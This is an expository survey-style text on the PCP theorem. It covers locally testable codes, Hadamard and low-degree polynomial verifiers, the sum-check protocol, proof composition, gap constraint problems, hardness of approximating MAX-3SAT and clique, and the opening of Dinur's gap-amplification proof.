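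Panteleev and Kalachev (2021), in *Asymptotically Good Quantum and Locally Testable Classical LDPC Codes*, obtained locally testable codes of every rate below 1/2 over any finite field. Their definition of testability requires the fraction of parity checks that a word violates to be at least a constant times its relative distance from the code. They also constructed sparse codes that protect quantum states with constant rate and relative distance, which settled a long-standing question.

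Those quantum codes were not known to be locally testable. In September 2026, Gay and Jeronimo added that property in *Asymptotically Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes*, and *Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes from Product Expansion* pursued the same goal. Cohen and colleagues took a different approach in October, which depends on higher-dimensional structures that nobody has yet shown to exist. Gay and Jeronimo caution that good quantum testable codes do not by themselves prove the quantum counterpart of the PCP theorem, which is still a conjecture.

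### Does local checking require such codes?

Researchers often describe locally testable codes as the combinatorial core of PCPs. Goldreich and Sudan report this belief but add that the relation is less immediate than most people think. Part of the relation is certain, since soundness by definition requires every string offered for a false claim to fail a constant fraction of the checks. Goldreich (2016) adds in *Lecture Notes on Locally Testable Codes and Proofs* that such a proof must be redundant, since otherwise nobody could verify it from a small portion.

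A proof can spread errors without being a codeword. In the one-bit test for graph non-isomorphism, described earlier, the table spreads errors but encodes no message, because when the two graphs are not isomorphic there is only one correct way to fill in the entries that the verifier might read. But that table is exponentially long, so the example leaves open whether a polynomially long proof for every problem in NP could do without codes. Goldreich and Sudan find codes with similar features implicit in the known constructions, and Cohen and colleagues call local testability a key ingredient even of Dinur's later proof, which works on graphs.

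The two definitions also differ in what must be rejected. A codeword tester must reject every word that is far from the code. A PCP verifier only has to reject strings offered for false claims, and if the claim is true, it may accept a string that looks nothing like the intended proof. Goldreich observes that the known constructions also reject strings that are far from every valid proof of a true claim, or can easily be changed to do so. But a valid proof here can be any string that the verifier always accepts, and such a string need not be one of the intended codewords.

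Goldreich and Sudan give an example of the difference. Typical PCPs contain the encoding of a polynomial in m variables, in which each variable should have degree at most d. The standard verifier also accepts polynomials whose total degree is at most m·d. With two variables and d = 3, it would accept x⁵y, although x has degree 5. The PCP remains sound because a valid certificate can still be extracted from such a polynomial, but the verifier does not test for the intended code. Goldreich and Sudan turned many PCPs into locally testable codes, with changes that they call nontrivial and, for a PCP, unnatural.

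A variant called a PCP of proximity links PCPs to locally testable codes more directly. Its verifier reads a few bits of a given word and a few bits of an accompanying proof, then decides whether the word is close to a specified set. An ordinary code becomes locally testable if the designer attaches such a proof to each codeword and repeats the codeword often enough that the proof takes up only a small part of the whole.

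In the other direction, a testable code does not automatically provide a PCP. The tester of the 2021 codes can establish that a string is close to a codeword, but not that the encoded message satisfies a formula. To check the formula, designers of PCPs usually also want to recover single bits of the message from a few queries, as the Hadamard code allows. Goldreich and Sudan cite a lower bound showing that codes that allow this with q queries must have length at least of order k^(1+1/(q−1)) for messages of length k, or k^1.5 for three queries. A code of constant rate therefore cannot allow such recovery with a constant number of queries. An earlier survey, *Short Locally Testable Codes and Proofs*, had asked in a single question whether testable codes and proofs of linear length exist. The 2021 codes showed that such codes do, but Cohen and colleagues still list linear-length PCPs among the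 central open problems of complexity theory.

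## Building a checkable proof from polynomials

The 1992 construction composes two verifiers. The outer one uses a code based on polynomials, and the inner one, which reads a constant number of bits, uses the Hadamard code.

### Turning clauses into quadratic equations

The Hadamard verifier checks systems of quadratic equations over two elements. Each variable is 0 or 1, 1 + 1 = 0 as before, and no term multiplies more than two variables. 3SAT translates into such systems. The clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so it holds exactly when

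(1 + x₁) · x₂ · (1 + x₃) = 0.

This multiplies three variables, but a quadratic equation can multiply at most two. Setting a new variable y equal to the product of the first two factors splits it into two quadratic equations: y = (1 + x₁)x₂ and y(1 + x₃) = 0.

Arora and Barak, in the chapter *PCP theorem and hardness of approximation*, give an example with five variables:

u₁u₂ + u₃u₄ + u₁u₅ = 1

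u₂u₃ + u₁u₄ = 0

u₁u₄ + u₃u₅ + u₃u₄ = 1

Setting every variable to 1 solves it. Since 0 · 0 = 0 and 1 · 1 = 1, a single variable uᵢ equals the product uᵢuᵢ, so every term counts as a product of two variables. The equations are then linear in the n² products, and ordinary elimination would quickly find satisfying values for the products, if any exist. But the products must all come from one assignment u. For example, the equations u₁ = 0 and u₁u₂ = 1 have no common solution, but a dishonest prover could write down 0 for u₁ and 1 for u₁u₂.

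### An exponentially long proof

The proof consists of two Hadamard codewords. The first table, f, encodes the n-bit assignment u, so its entry f(r) is the sum of those uᵢ for which rᵢ is 1. The second table, g, encodes the products uᵢuⱼ. For every n × n grid of zeros and ones, it lists the sum of the products for which the grid has a 1 in row i and column j. Together the tables have 2^n + 2^(n²) bits, so a ten-bit assignment needs a proof of 1,024 + 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, bits. Beame and Sabharwal explain that the proof has to give the value of every possible quadratic expression because the prover cannot know which combination of equations the verifier will choose.

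The verifier first runs the linearity test on both tables. About 2,300 runs on each are enough to reject, with probability 90%, a table that differs from every codeword in more than 0.1% of its positions. The verifier then recovers each value it needs from two random positions, as in the previous section, and gets a wrong value at most 0.2% of the time.

Next it checks that the two tables belong together. It picks two random strings r and s and reads f(r) and f(s). The product f(r) · f(s) is the sum of all products uᵢuⱼ with rᵢ = 1 and sⱼ = 1, so it should equal the entry of g for the grid that has ones in exactly those places. Suppose the prover of the impossible system above writes f for the assignment 01, and builds g with u₁u₂ equal to 1 and every other product correct, including u₂u₁. Both tables are perfect codewords, and g satisfies both equations. But the two sides of the check differ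 by r₁s₂, so it fails whenever r₁ and s₂ are both 1, which happens a quarter of the time.

A quarter is also the lowest possible chance of catching a mismatch. Take the grid that g encodes, subtract the correct grid of products, and suppose the difference is not all zeros. In each row, add up the columns that s selects. For at least half of the choices of s, some row has an odd sum. Given such an s, half of the choices of r select an odd number of the rows with odd sums, and the check fails. Ten runs find the mismatch with probability about 94%. *The PCP Theorem in Lean*, a plan for verifying this proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument, gives the bound for arithmetic on any finite number of elements q. The check wrongly accepts with probability at most (2q − 1)/q², which is 3/4 for two elements but only about 2% for 101.

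Finally, the verifier adds up a random selection of the equations, as it did for the linear system in the previous section. Adding the first and third equations of the example gives u₁u₂ + u₁u₄ + u₁u₅ + u₃u₅ = 0, and a single entry of g gives the value of the left side. If any equation is broken, the sum is again false for half of the selections.

Hansen and Rasmussen (2010), in *PCP based on Linearity Testing*, repeat these steps until each of four errors has probability at most 0.1: a bad table passes the linearity test, a recovered value is wrong, mismatched tables pass the consistency check, or an unsatisfied equation goes undetected. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 0.4. With the numbers above, it reads about 14,000 bits, nearly all of them for the linearity test. That is far more than the ten bits in an assignment to ten variables, but the verifier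 would read the same number for a million variables.

### Arithmetic in place of logic

Shorter proofs require a more compact code, and polynomials over a larger field provide one. A field is a set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division work. For any prime p, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a field if every result is reduced modulo p. The examples below use p = 101, and |F| is the number of elements in a field F.

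Arithmetization replaces the logic of a formula with arithmetic that gives the same results on 0 and 1. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). For the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), the expression

(1 − x₁) · x₂ · (1 − x₃)

equals 1 if an assignment violates the clause and 0 if it does not. The expression also has a value where the variables are not truth values. At x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, x₃ = 4 it equals 9. The verifier does most of its checking at points like this, because a random element of a large field is rarely 0 or 1.

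The verifier has the formula, so it can evaluate the arithmetized version at any point. This is also why such proofs do not relativize, because an oracle answers queries without revealing any formula that the verifier could arithmetize. The assignment poses a similar problem. As Beame and Re (2004) point out in *Probablistically Checkable Proofs*, it is only a list of bits, and the verifier also needs its values at other points of the field, so the prover has to supply them.

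### Low-degree extensions

The prover first gives each variable an address. With four variables, the addresses are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The satisfying assignment from the first section, in which x₃ is false and the other three variables are true, becomes a function A with A(00) = 1, A(01) = 1, A(10) = 0 and A(11) = 1. Beame and Re show that exactly one polynomial agrees with A at these addresses and has degree at most 1 in each coordinate. To find it, take for each address a product that is 1 there and 0 at the other addresses, multiply it by the bit stored at that address, and add up the results:

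Â(s, t) = (1 − s)(1 − t) + (1 − s)t + st = 1 − s + st

The low-degree extension of A is the table of values of Â at every pair of field elements. When p = 101, the table has 101² = 10,201 entries, and the entry at (2, 3) is 5.

Changing x₃ to true makes every bit 1, and the extension becomes the constant polynomial 1. The old and new polynomials agree only where s(1 − t) = 0, that is, where s = 0 or t = 1. These are only 201 of the 10,201 points, so changing one bit of the assignment changes about 98% of the table.

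This is an instance of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which Apon uses for the same purpose in *From IP=PSPACE to NP=PCP(log, 1)*. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points. Degree here counts all variables together, so st has degree 2 and the bound is 2/101. For one variable, the lemma holds because the difference of the two polynomials is nonzero and has degree at most d, so it has at most d roots. With more variables, if d < |F|, there is a direction in which the difference keeps its full degree on every line. The parallel lines in that direction cover all the points, and each line has at most d roots among its |F| points. A lower degree makes errors easier to catch, and *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives this as the advantage of extensions with degree 1 in each coordinate.

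Binary addresses, however, make the table slightly longer than any polynomial in n. An assignment to n variables needs log n coordinates, so the table has |F|^(log n) entries, and the field F has to grow with n. Beame and Sabharwal avoid this by writing the addresses in base log n, which shortens them to log n / log log n digits. The degree in each coordinate can then be as high as log n − 1, so the field has to grow from about (log n)² elements to about (log n)⁴ to keep errors rare. For 65,536 variables, log n is 16. Ignoring constant factors, binary addresses have 16 digits over a field of 256 elements, which gives a table of 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries. Base-16 addresses have four digits over a field of 65,536 elements, which gives 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, or n⁴. A Hadamard codeword for the same assignment would have 2^65,536 bits.

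### Testing whether a table has low degree

A dishonest prover can fill the table with anything, so the verifier needs a low-degree test as a counterpart to the linearity test. *Some Improvements to Total Degree Tests* (Friedl and Sudan, 2013) describes such a test as a collection of simple local rules. A function that satisfies many of the rules must be close to a low-degree polynomial.

The usual rules concern lines, each consisting of the points a + zb, where a and b are fixed points and z runs through the field. On any line, a polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree at most d in z alone. For instance, on the line through (1, 2) and (2, 3), Â becomes z² + 2z + 2. At (2, 3), where z = 1, its value is 5. A second table in the proof lists the d + 1 coefficients of this one-variable polynomial for every line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point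 on it, reads the line's coefficients, and compares the value they give at that point with the point's entry in the main table.

*An Improved Line-Point Low-Degree Test* (Harsha, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) states the guarantee that Friedl and Sudan proved. If the field is larger than some constant times d, and the comparison fails with probability at most δ, where δ is below 1%, then the table differs from a polynomial of degree d in at most a fraction 4δ of its positions. For example, a table that fails 0.5% of the time differs from such a polynomial in at most 2% of its positions. Ronitt Rubinfeld and Sudan, who introduced the test, could prove such a guarantee only for failure rates below about 1/d. A verifier needs on the order of d runs to detect a rate that low, and d grows with n. The second of the 1992 papers extended the analysis to a constant failure rate, which Harsha and colleagues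 call crucial to reaching a constant number of queries.

The choice of lines also matters. The verifier tosses coins to choose a line, and the number of tosses limits the length of the proof. Using fewer lines reduces the number of tosses but can weaken the test. For example, the polynomial xy has degree 2 but is linear on every horizontal and vertical line, so a test for degree 1 that used only those lines would accept it. Harsha, Kopparty and colleagues (2026), in *On derandomizing the line-point low-degree test*, found a more serious failure for functions of two variables over a field of q elements. They restricted the test to about q^1.5 of the roughly q² lines and constructed a function that, on average, agrees with a polynomial of degree ½√q at about half the points of each line. Yet every two-variable polynomial of comparable degree agrees with the function on only a fraction of the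 order of 1/√q of the whole table. The example needs a field in which adding 1 to itself a few times gives 0. The same paper shows that lines in a few directions are enough once the field is large compared with the square of the degree.

A table that passes may still contain scattered errors, so the verifier again computes the value it needs from other entries instead of reading it directly. It draws a random line through the point in question, reads the table at d + 1 other points on the line, and finds the polynomial of degree d that fits them. Beame and Sabharwal show that if a fraction δ of the table is wrong, this gives the correct value with probability at least 1 − (d + 1)δ.

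### The sum-check protocol

The verifier still has to check a fact about the whole assignment without reading all of it. It does this with the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed for the permanent in 1989. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes the protocol as turning a claim about the sum of a polynomial over all 0/1 points into a claim about the polynomial's value at one random point.

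Suppose a prover claims that four variables are true in the assignment above, when only three are. The number of true variables is Â(0, 0) + Â(0, 1) + Â(1, 0) + Â(1, 1), which is 3. All calculations are modulo 101.

In the first round, the verifier leaves s open and asks for the polynomial Â(s, 0) + Â(s, 1). The correct answer is 2 − s, but its values at s = 0 and s = 1 add up to 3, which would expose the false claim. The prover needs a polynomial of degree at most 1 whose two values add up to 4, so it sends the constant 2. The verifier confirms that 2 + 2 = 4 and picks a random value for s, say 5. The prover's polynomial equals 2 there, so the prover must now defend the claim that Â(5, 0) + Â(5, 1) = 2, which is also false because the correct value is −3, or 98 modulo 101.

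In the second round, the verifier asks for Â(5, t) as a polynomial in t. The correct answer, 5t − 4, would again expose the prover, so the prover sends the constant 1 instead, since 1 + 1 = 2. The verifier picks t = 7, looks up Â(5, 7) in the table and finds 31. The prover's polynomial gives 1, so the verifier rejects.

The prover would have escaped detection only if s had been 0 in the first round, where 2 and 2 − s agree, or t had been 1 in the second, where 1 and 5t − 4 agree. The chance of hitting either value is at most 2/101. For a polynomial in N variables with degree at most d in each, the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most Nd/|F|, because in some round a wrong polynomial must agree with the right one at a random point. With 30 variables the sum has about a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial. *Soundness of the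 GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) imports this soundness theorem from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of computer-checked proofs.

A written proof lists in advance the polynomial that an honest prover would send after every possible sequence of random values, because there is no prover to answer questions.

To check a formula, the verifier applies the protocol to a sum with one term for every possible clause, whether or not the formula contains it. Three binary variable addresses and three negation bits specify a clause. With four variables, each address takes two bits, so a clause takes nine bits and the sum has 512 terms. A term is 1 if the formula contains that clause and the assignment violates it, and 0 otherwise. The assignment satisfies the formula exactly when every term is 0.

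The verifier multiplies each term by a random weight before checking that the sum is 0, because without weights, 101 violated clauses would also add up to 0 modulo 101. Beame and Sabharwal pick one random field element for each bit position in a clause's description, and weight each clause by the product of the elements for the bits that are 1. If some term is not 0, the weighted sum is a nonzero polynomial in the random elements, so by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma it rarely equals 0.

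At the end of the protocol, the verifier must evaluate the summed expression at one random point. It can compute for itself the part that depends on the formula. For the rest, it needs the values of Â at three points, one for each variable in a clause. These points are random, so the verifier will probably not read the truth value of any variable.

### Composition

After the polynomial verifier tosses its coins, it only has to check a condition on m bits, where m is a power of log n. A computer can check this condition quickly, so the claim that the bits satisfy it can have its own checkable proof.

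A composed proof contains the original, outer proof and one inner proof for each outcome of the outer verifier's coin tosses. Each inner proof is meant to show that the outer verifier would have accepted on that outcome. The composed verifier tosses the outer coins and works out which m positions the outer verifier would have read. It then runs the inner verifier on the inner proof for that outcome, without reading all m bits.

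An ordinary PCP would not work as the inner proof, because it would only establish that some m bits exist that the outer verifier would accept. Such bits usually exist even when the claim is false. A dishonest prover could make up suitable bits for each outcome, giving the same position of the outer proof a 0 in one inner proof and a 1 in another. The inner verifier therefore has to check the bits that are actually in the outer proof. But it can't read all m of them, since composition is meant to avoid that, and a small sample will probably miss a single wrong bit.

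The prover solves this problem by writing the outer proof in encoded blocks. The encodings of an acceptable and an unacceptable block differ in a large fraction of positions, so the inner verifier only has to detect inputs that are far from every acceptable one. A proof for this purpose is a PCP of proximity, introduced in the previous section. Harsha and Cotter (2007), in *NP ⊆ PCP [poly, O(1)]*, extend the exponentially long Hadamard proof into one. The proof is meant to show that a given circuit, a network of logical gates, outputs 1 on a given input. The assignment u can include the input bits as well as the values at the gates, so the table f encodes the input too. After the three usual checks, the verifier picks a random bit of the actual input and compares it with the value recovered from f. If the actual and encoded inputs differ in 10% of their bits, each comparison detects this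 about 10% of the time.

Using a proof of proximity also constrains the outer verifier. When the claim is false, the m bits must usually be far from anything the outer verifier would accept, because the inner verifier may accept bits that are only close to acceptable ones. A verifier that reads thousands of separate bits can't guarantee this, since one of them might decide the outcome. Arora and his co-authors therefore rearranged the polynomial verifier to read a constant number of long blocks. To get a polynomial's values at many points, it takes a curve through all of them and reads one block describing the polynomial on that curve. It then compares this block with the main table at a random point of the curve. With only a constant number of encoded blocks, an error in any one of them affects a constant fraction of what the outer verifier would read. Beame and Sabharwal call the consistency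 checks between the two levels "quite hairy" and leave out the details.

Each composition loses some soundness. If the outer verifier would reject on half of its coin outcomes, and the inner verifier rejects with probability one half on each of those, the composed verifier rejects a false claim with probability at least one quarter. Three repetitions bring the error back below one half. Since the number of compositions is constant, the total number of queries stays constant.

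### Reaching a constant number of queries

Composing the polynomial verifier directly with the Hadamard verifier takes too many coins, and the outline by Beame and Sabharwal corrects this with a second composition. The 1992 paper used a different order and first composed the polynomial verifier with itself. On a claim of m bits, the number of bits the inner copy reads is a power of log m, which is a power of log log n. The Hadamard verifier comes last. The number of coins it uses grows as the square of the claim's length, but by then the claim is so short that this square is less than log n for large n.

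| Verifier | Coins tossed | Bits read |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial verifier | log n | a power of log n |
| Composed with itself | log n + log log n | a power of log log n |
| Then composed with the Hadamard verifier | log n + a power of log log n | constant |

Constant factors are again omitted. In every row the number of coins is O(log n), so the proof has polynomial length.

The scheme doesn't help at ordinary sizes. For a claim of a million bits, log n is about 20 and its cube is 8,000. The logarithm of 8,000 is about 13, and the cube of that is about 2,200. A Hadamard proof for a claim of that size would have around 2^4,800,000 bits. But the theorem only requires a bound that holds as n grows, and log log n grows so slowly that the Hadamard tables eventually become shorter than n bits.

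In their textbook, Arora and Barak use only one part of the original argument, the exponentially long Hadamard proof. They replace the rest with Irit Dinur's later proof, which works with constraint satisfaction problems.

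## Checkable proofs as constraint problems with a gap

A constraint satisfaction problem, or CSP, consists of some variables and a list of conditions, each on only a few of the variables. The aim is to find an assignment that satisfies as many conditions as possible. The PCP theorem can also be stated in terms of CSPs, without mentioning proofs or verifiers. In this form, the theorem is that it is hard even to distinguish lists whose conditions can all be satisfied together from lists where every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the conditions. Each form implies the other, and both arguments are short.

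### Value and gap

Arora and Barak define a qCSP instance as a set of m constraints on n variables, where each variable is 0 or 1 and each constraint depends on at most q of the variables. 3SAT is the special case in which q is 3 and every constraint is an "or". The value of an instance is the largest fraction of its constraints that an assignment can satisfy, so an instance is satisfiable exactly when its value is 1.

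The three equations from the Hadamard code example, a₁ + a₂ = 1, a₂ + a₃ = 1 and a₁ + a₃ = 1 modulo 2, form an instance with q = 2 and m = 3. The assignment 101 satisfies two of them and no assignment satisfies all three, so the value is 2/3. Another instance consists of the eight possible clauses that contain each of three variables or its negation. Every assignment breaks exactly one clause, so the value is 7/8. In a lecture in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (Harsha and Charikar, 2010), Dana Moshkovitz shows that no formula with three different variables in each clause has a lower value. A random assignment breaks each clause with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and some assignment must do at least that well.

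MAX-3SAT is the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A ρ-approximation algorithm always finds an assignment that satisfies at least ρ times the maximum number of clauses. If the best assignment satisfies 1,000 clauses and ρ is 0.9, the algorithm must find one that satisfies at least 900.

A gap problem is the task of deciding whether an instance has value 1 or value at most ρ, where ρ is a fixed number below 1. An algorithm may answer anything on instances with values in between. The second form of the PCP theorem is that this problem is NP-hard for some constants q and ρ. This means that for every problem in NP, a polynomial-time procedure f turns a claim x into an instance f(x) whose value is 1 if x is true and at most ρ if x is false.

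### From a verifier to constraints

Suppose 3SAT has a verifier that tosses c·log₂ n coins and reads q bits of the proof. Each outcome of the coin tosses determines one check on q bits. We can treat each bit of the proof as a variable and each check as a constraint.

An assignment to these variables is then a proof string, and the fraction of constraints it satisfies is the probability that the verifier accepts the string. A true claim gives an instance of value 1 by completeness, and a false claim gives one of value at most 1/2 by soundness.

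The translation has to run in polynomial time, which it does because there are only n^c outcomes. A computer works out each constraint by running the verifier on all 2^q combinations of bits the verifier might read. The Hadamard verifier from the previous section would not work here because it tosses about n² coins, so the list of constraints would have about 2^(n²) entries.

### From constraints to a verifier

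For the other direction, suppose a procedure f with the required gap exists. The verifier computes f(x) and treats the proof as an assignment to its variables. It picks one of the m constraints at random, reads the values of its variables, and accepts if the constraint holds. This takes at most q queries and about log₂ m coins, which is O(log n) because m is polynomial in n. If x is true, the verifier always accepts a satisfying assignment. If x is false, it accepts any string with probability at most ρ. Repeating the check a constant number of times reduces this probability to at most one half.

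This is the one-clause test that failed on ordinary 3SAT certificates. It works here because the verifier picks from the constraints of f(x), of which every assignment breaks a constant fraction when the claim is false. Trevisan (2008), in *Notes for Lecture 15*, states the consequence: any reduction from an NP-complete problem that creates such a gap proves the PCP theorem. The prover doesn't have to solve f(x) from scratch, because, as Arora and Barak note, the known reductions also translate certificates efficiently. They match the two forms as follows:

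| Checkable proof | Constraint problem |
|---|---|
| Verifier, for a given claim | List of constraints |
| Proof string | Assignment to the variables |
| Length of the proof | Number of variables |
| Number of queries | Variables in each constraint |
| Number of coins | Logarithm of the number of constraints |
| Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Highest value of an instance built from a false claim |

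### Carrying the gap to MAX-3SAT

The constraints so far can be any conditions on q bits, but 3SAT allows only clauses of up to three literals, so the conversion takes two steps. The first step replaces each constraint with a set of clauses, one to exclude each combination of bits that the constraint rejects. The equation a₁ + a₂ = 1 rejects 00 and 11, so it becomes (a₁ or a₂) and (not a₁ or not a₂). Since q bits have 2^q combinations, a constraint becomes at most 2^q clauses of at most q literals each.

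The second step splits long clauses by adding new variables. For example, (a or b or c or d) becomes

(a or b or y) and (not y or c or d).

The clause "a or b or c or d" can be split into two shorter clauses, "a or b or y" and "c or d or not y", where y is a new variable. If the long clause holds, both short clauses hold when y is set to false if a or b is true, and to true otherwise. If a, b, c and d are all false, the first short clause is true only if y is true and the second only if y is false, so one of them fails. Splitting a clause of q literals this way produces at most q short clauses. A constraint on q bits can be written as at most 2^q clauses of q literals, so it becomes at most q·2^q short clauses.

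A satisfiable list of m constraints becomes a satisfiable formula. If the claim is false, every assignment breaks at least m/2 constraints, and each broken constraint leaves at least one of its own clauses broken. The formula has at most q·2^q·m clauses in total, so the broken fraction is at least

(m/2) / (q·2^q·m) = 1/(q·2^(q+1)).

For q = 10, this is 1/20,480, or about 0.005%. At least half of the constraints were broken before the conversion, but afterward we can guarantee only that at least one clause in 20,480 is broken. The fraction still does not depend on n, which is all the theorem requires. With the million queries estimated for the first construction, the same formula guarantees only about one broken clause in 10^301,036. Verifiers with fewer queries give better bounds, and Håstad's three-query verifier led to the exact threshold for MAX-3SAT.

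### Why a good approximation would decide an NP-complete problem

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm for MAX-3SAT always satisfies at least 99.996% of the largest possible number of clauses. Suppose also that, for a verifier with q = 10, the conversion turns a claim into a formula with 20,480,000 clauses. If the claim is true, some assignment satisfies every clause, so the algorithm finds an assignment that leaves at most 0.004% of them, or 819 clauses, unsatisfied. If the claim is false, every assignment leaves at least 1,000 unsatisfied. Counting the unsatisfied clauses in the algorithm's answer therefore shows whether the claim is true.

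The original claim could be that a 3SAT formula is satisfiable, whichever formula we are given. The algorithm would then decide an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. The same argument works for any gap. If false claims always lead to a value of at most ρ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than ρ times the optimum unless P = NP.

### The earlier reduction to clique

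The 1991 result on cliques instead translated the verifier directly into a graph. In *Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques*, Feige, Goldwasser and colleagues create a vertex for each accepting view. A view is one outcome of the coins together with the bits the verifier reads on that outcome. An edge joins two accepting views if they are consistent, meaning they give the same value to every position they share.

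The three equations above make a small example. The verifier picks one equation at random and reads its two variables. It accepts 01 and 10 for each equation, so the graph has six vertices:

1. a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1
2. a₂ = 1, a₃ = 0
3. a₃ = 0, a₁ = 1
4. a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0
5. a₂ = 0, a₃ = 1
6. a₃ = 1, a₁ = 0

Each view is consistent with the next one in the list, the sixth is consistent with the first, and there are no other edges. The graph is a ring, so its largest clique has two vertices. Changing the third equation to a₁ + a₃ = 0 gives the system two solutions, 010 and 101. The accepting views for that equation become 00 and 11, and the graph becomes two separate triangles, one for each solution. The largest clique now has three vertices, one for each equation.

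In general, the size of the largest clique equals the number of coin outcomes on which the best proof string makes the verifier accept. Feige and colleagues prove this in two steps. First, the accepting views of any single string are consistent with each other, so they form a clique. Second, the views in any clique never give two values to the same position, so they combine into one string, with arbitrary bits in the positions none of them covers. The verifier accepts this string on every outcome in the clique. These outcomes are all different, because two different views with the same coins disagree on some bit. *PCP and NP* (Beame and Moore, 2004) uses this last fact to check that no clique can have more than 2^r vertices, where r is the number of coins.

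A true claim therefore gives a graph with a clique of size 2^r, and a false claim gives a graph whose largest clique is at most half that size. An algorithm that approximates the largest clique to within a factor better than 2 could tell the two cases apart. Harsha and Sridharan (2007), in *Lecture 2*, describe the graph as 2^r layers, one for each outcome of the coin tosses, with 2^q views in each, so it has at most 2^(r+q) vertices. For the number of coins and queries the 1991 verifier used, this was slightly more than polynomial, so the first result did not show that such an algorithm would imply P = NP.

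More queries make this graph larger but leave the factor of two unchanged, whereas in the conversion to MAX-3SAT they shrink the gap. With q = log₂ n, the guaranteed fraction of broken clauses would be 1/(2n·log₂ n), which goes to zero as n grows. The main theorem of Arora and Safra, with O(log n) coins and queries, was therefore enough to prove that approximating clique is NP-hard, but the result for MAX-3SAT required the constant number of queries in the second 1992 paper.

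The gap for cliques can also grow if the verifier runs ℓ times and accepts only when every run accepts. A false claim then gives a clique at most 1/2^ℓ as large as a true one. Feige and colleagues point out that this repetition matches a known operation on graphs. The vertices of the new graph are pairs of old vertices, and an edge joins two pairs if, in each coordinate, their entries are equal or adjacent. This squares the size of the largest clique. The ring of six becomes a graph on 36 vertices with a largest clique of 4, and the two triangles become one with a largest clique of 9, so the ratio falls from 2/3 to 4/9. Repetition cannot widen the gap in the same way for MAX-3SAT, where the value never falls below 7/8 if every clause has three different variables.

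Arora (1998), in *The Approximability of NP-hard Problems*, recalls that for a while researchers thought the link between proof checking and approximation was a coincidence. They began to change their minds when the PCP theorem turned out to be equivalent to the hardness of approximating a class of problems that includes MAX-3SAT.

### Why the Cook–Levin reduction gives no such gap

The standard translation into 3SAT goes back to work by Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin in the early 1970s. Its variables record the state of the ordinary verifier at each step of a run on the claim and an unknown certificate. Its clauses require the run to start correctly, each step to follow from the one before, and the verifier to accept at the end.

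Even if the claim is false, one can run the verifier on an arbitrary certificate and record the run as an assignment to the formula's variables. The start and all the steps are correct, so the only broken clause is the one that requires acceptance. With 20,480,000 clauses, this assignment satisfies more than 99.99999% of them, and a computer can find it easily whether or not the claim is true. The approximation algorithm described above could not distinguish the two cases, because it may break 819 clauses even when the formula is satisfiable. Arora and Barak quote Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, who wrote about this obstacle in 1988 and called computation "an inherently unstable, non-robust" object.

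Reductions that start from these formulas have the same weakness. Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, gives the example of independent sets, which are sets of points in a graph with no two joined. The standard reduction turns a formula into a graph that has an independent set of some size k exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An assignment that breaks c clauses gives an independent set of size k − c. A set of size k − 1 is therefore always easy to find in a graph built from a Cook–Levin formula.

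The older reductions did give results for problems that are hard even when the optimum is a small fixed number. In graph colouring, for example, no two joined points may have the same colour, and deciding whether a graph needs three colours or four is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always use fewer than 4/3 times the minimum number of colours.

Every unsatisfiable list of m constraints has a value of at most 1 − 1/m, because each assignment breaks at least one constraint. Carlson (2016) observes in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs (PCP)* that the NP-completeness of 3SAT therefore already makes a gap problem hard, but with a gap of 1/m that shrinks as the formula grows. Dinur's proof starts from this gap and enlarges it until it is constant.

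## Dinur's proof by gap amplification

In April 2005, Irit Dinur posted a new proof of the theorem, *The PCP Theorem by gap amplification* (Dinur, 2005); the journal version appeared in 2007. The proof repeats one transformation on a list of constraints, and each round at least doubles the gap until it reaches a fixed constant. Radhakrishnan and Sudan call the construction "dramatically simple (and radically new)". Dinur and Omer Reingold had proposed an iterative approach in 2004, but the proofs it produced were still longer than any polynomial in n.

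### The main lemma

Dinur works with constraint graphs. Each vertex is a variable that takes a colour from a fixed set, the alphabet, and each edge is a constraint on the two variables it joins. Graph colouring with three colours is an example, and because it is NP-complete, any claim in NP can be translated into such a graph. For a false claim, a graph with m edges starts with a gap of at least 1/m.

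The alphabet needs more than two colours. With two, each edge would be a condition on two bits, and a computer can quickly decide whether a list of such conditions has a solution. Harsha (2007) states in *Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* that a verifier for NP that reads single bits must therefore read at least three of them, unless P = NP. Radhakrishnan and Sudan use 16 colours.

Let unsat(G) be the smallest fraction of edges that any colouring of G breaks. The main lemma says that there are constants C and α > 0, and a polynomial-time procedure that turns a graph G into a graph G′ over the same alphabet, such that:

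- G′ is at most C times as large as G.
- If unsat(G) = 0, then unsat(G′) = 0.
- If unsat(G) > 0, then unsat(G′) is at least 2·unsat(G) or at least α.

Suppose that m = 1,000,000 and every colouring breaks at least one edge. Unless the gap has already reached α, every colouring breaks at least two edges in a million after one round, and at least 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%, after ten. The gap must reach α within twenty rounds, because twenty doublings would take it above 100%. If α were 1%, fourteen rounds would be enough, and a verifier that reads the colours at both ends of a random edge would then catch a false claim with probability at least 1%.

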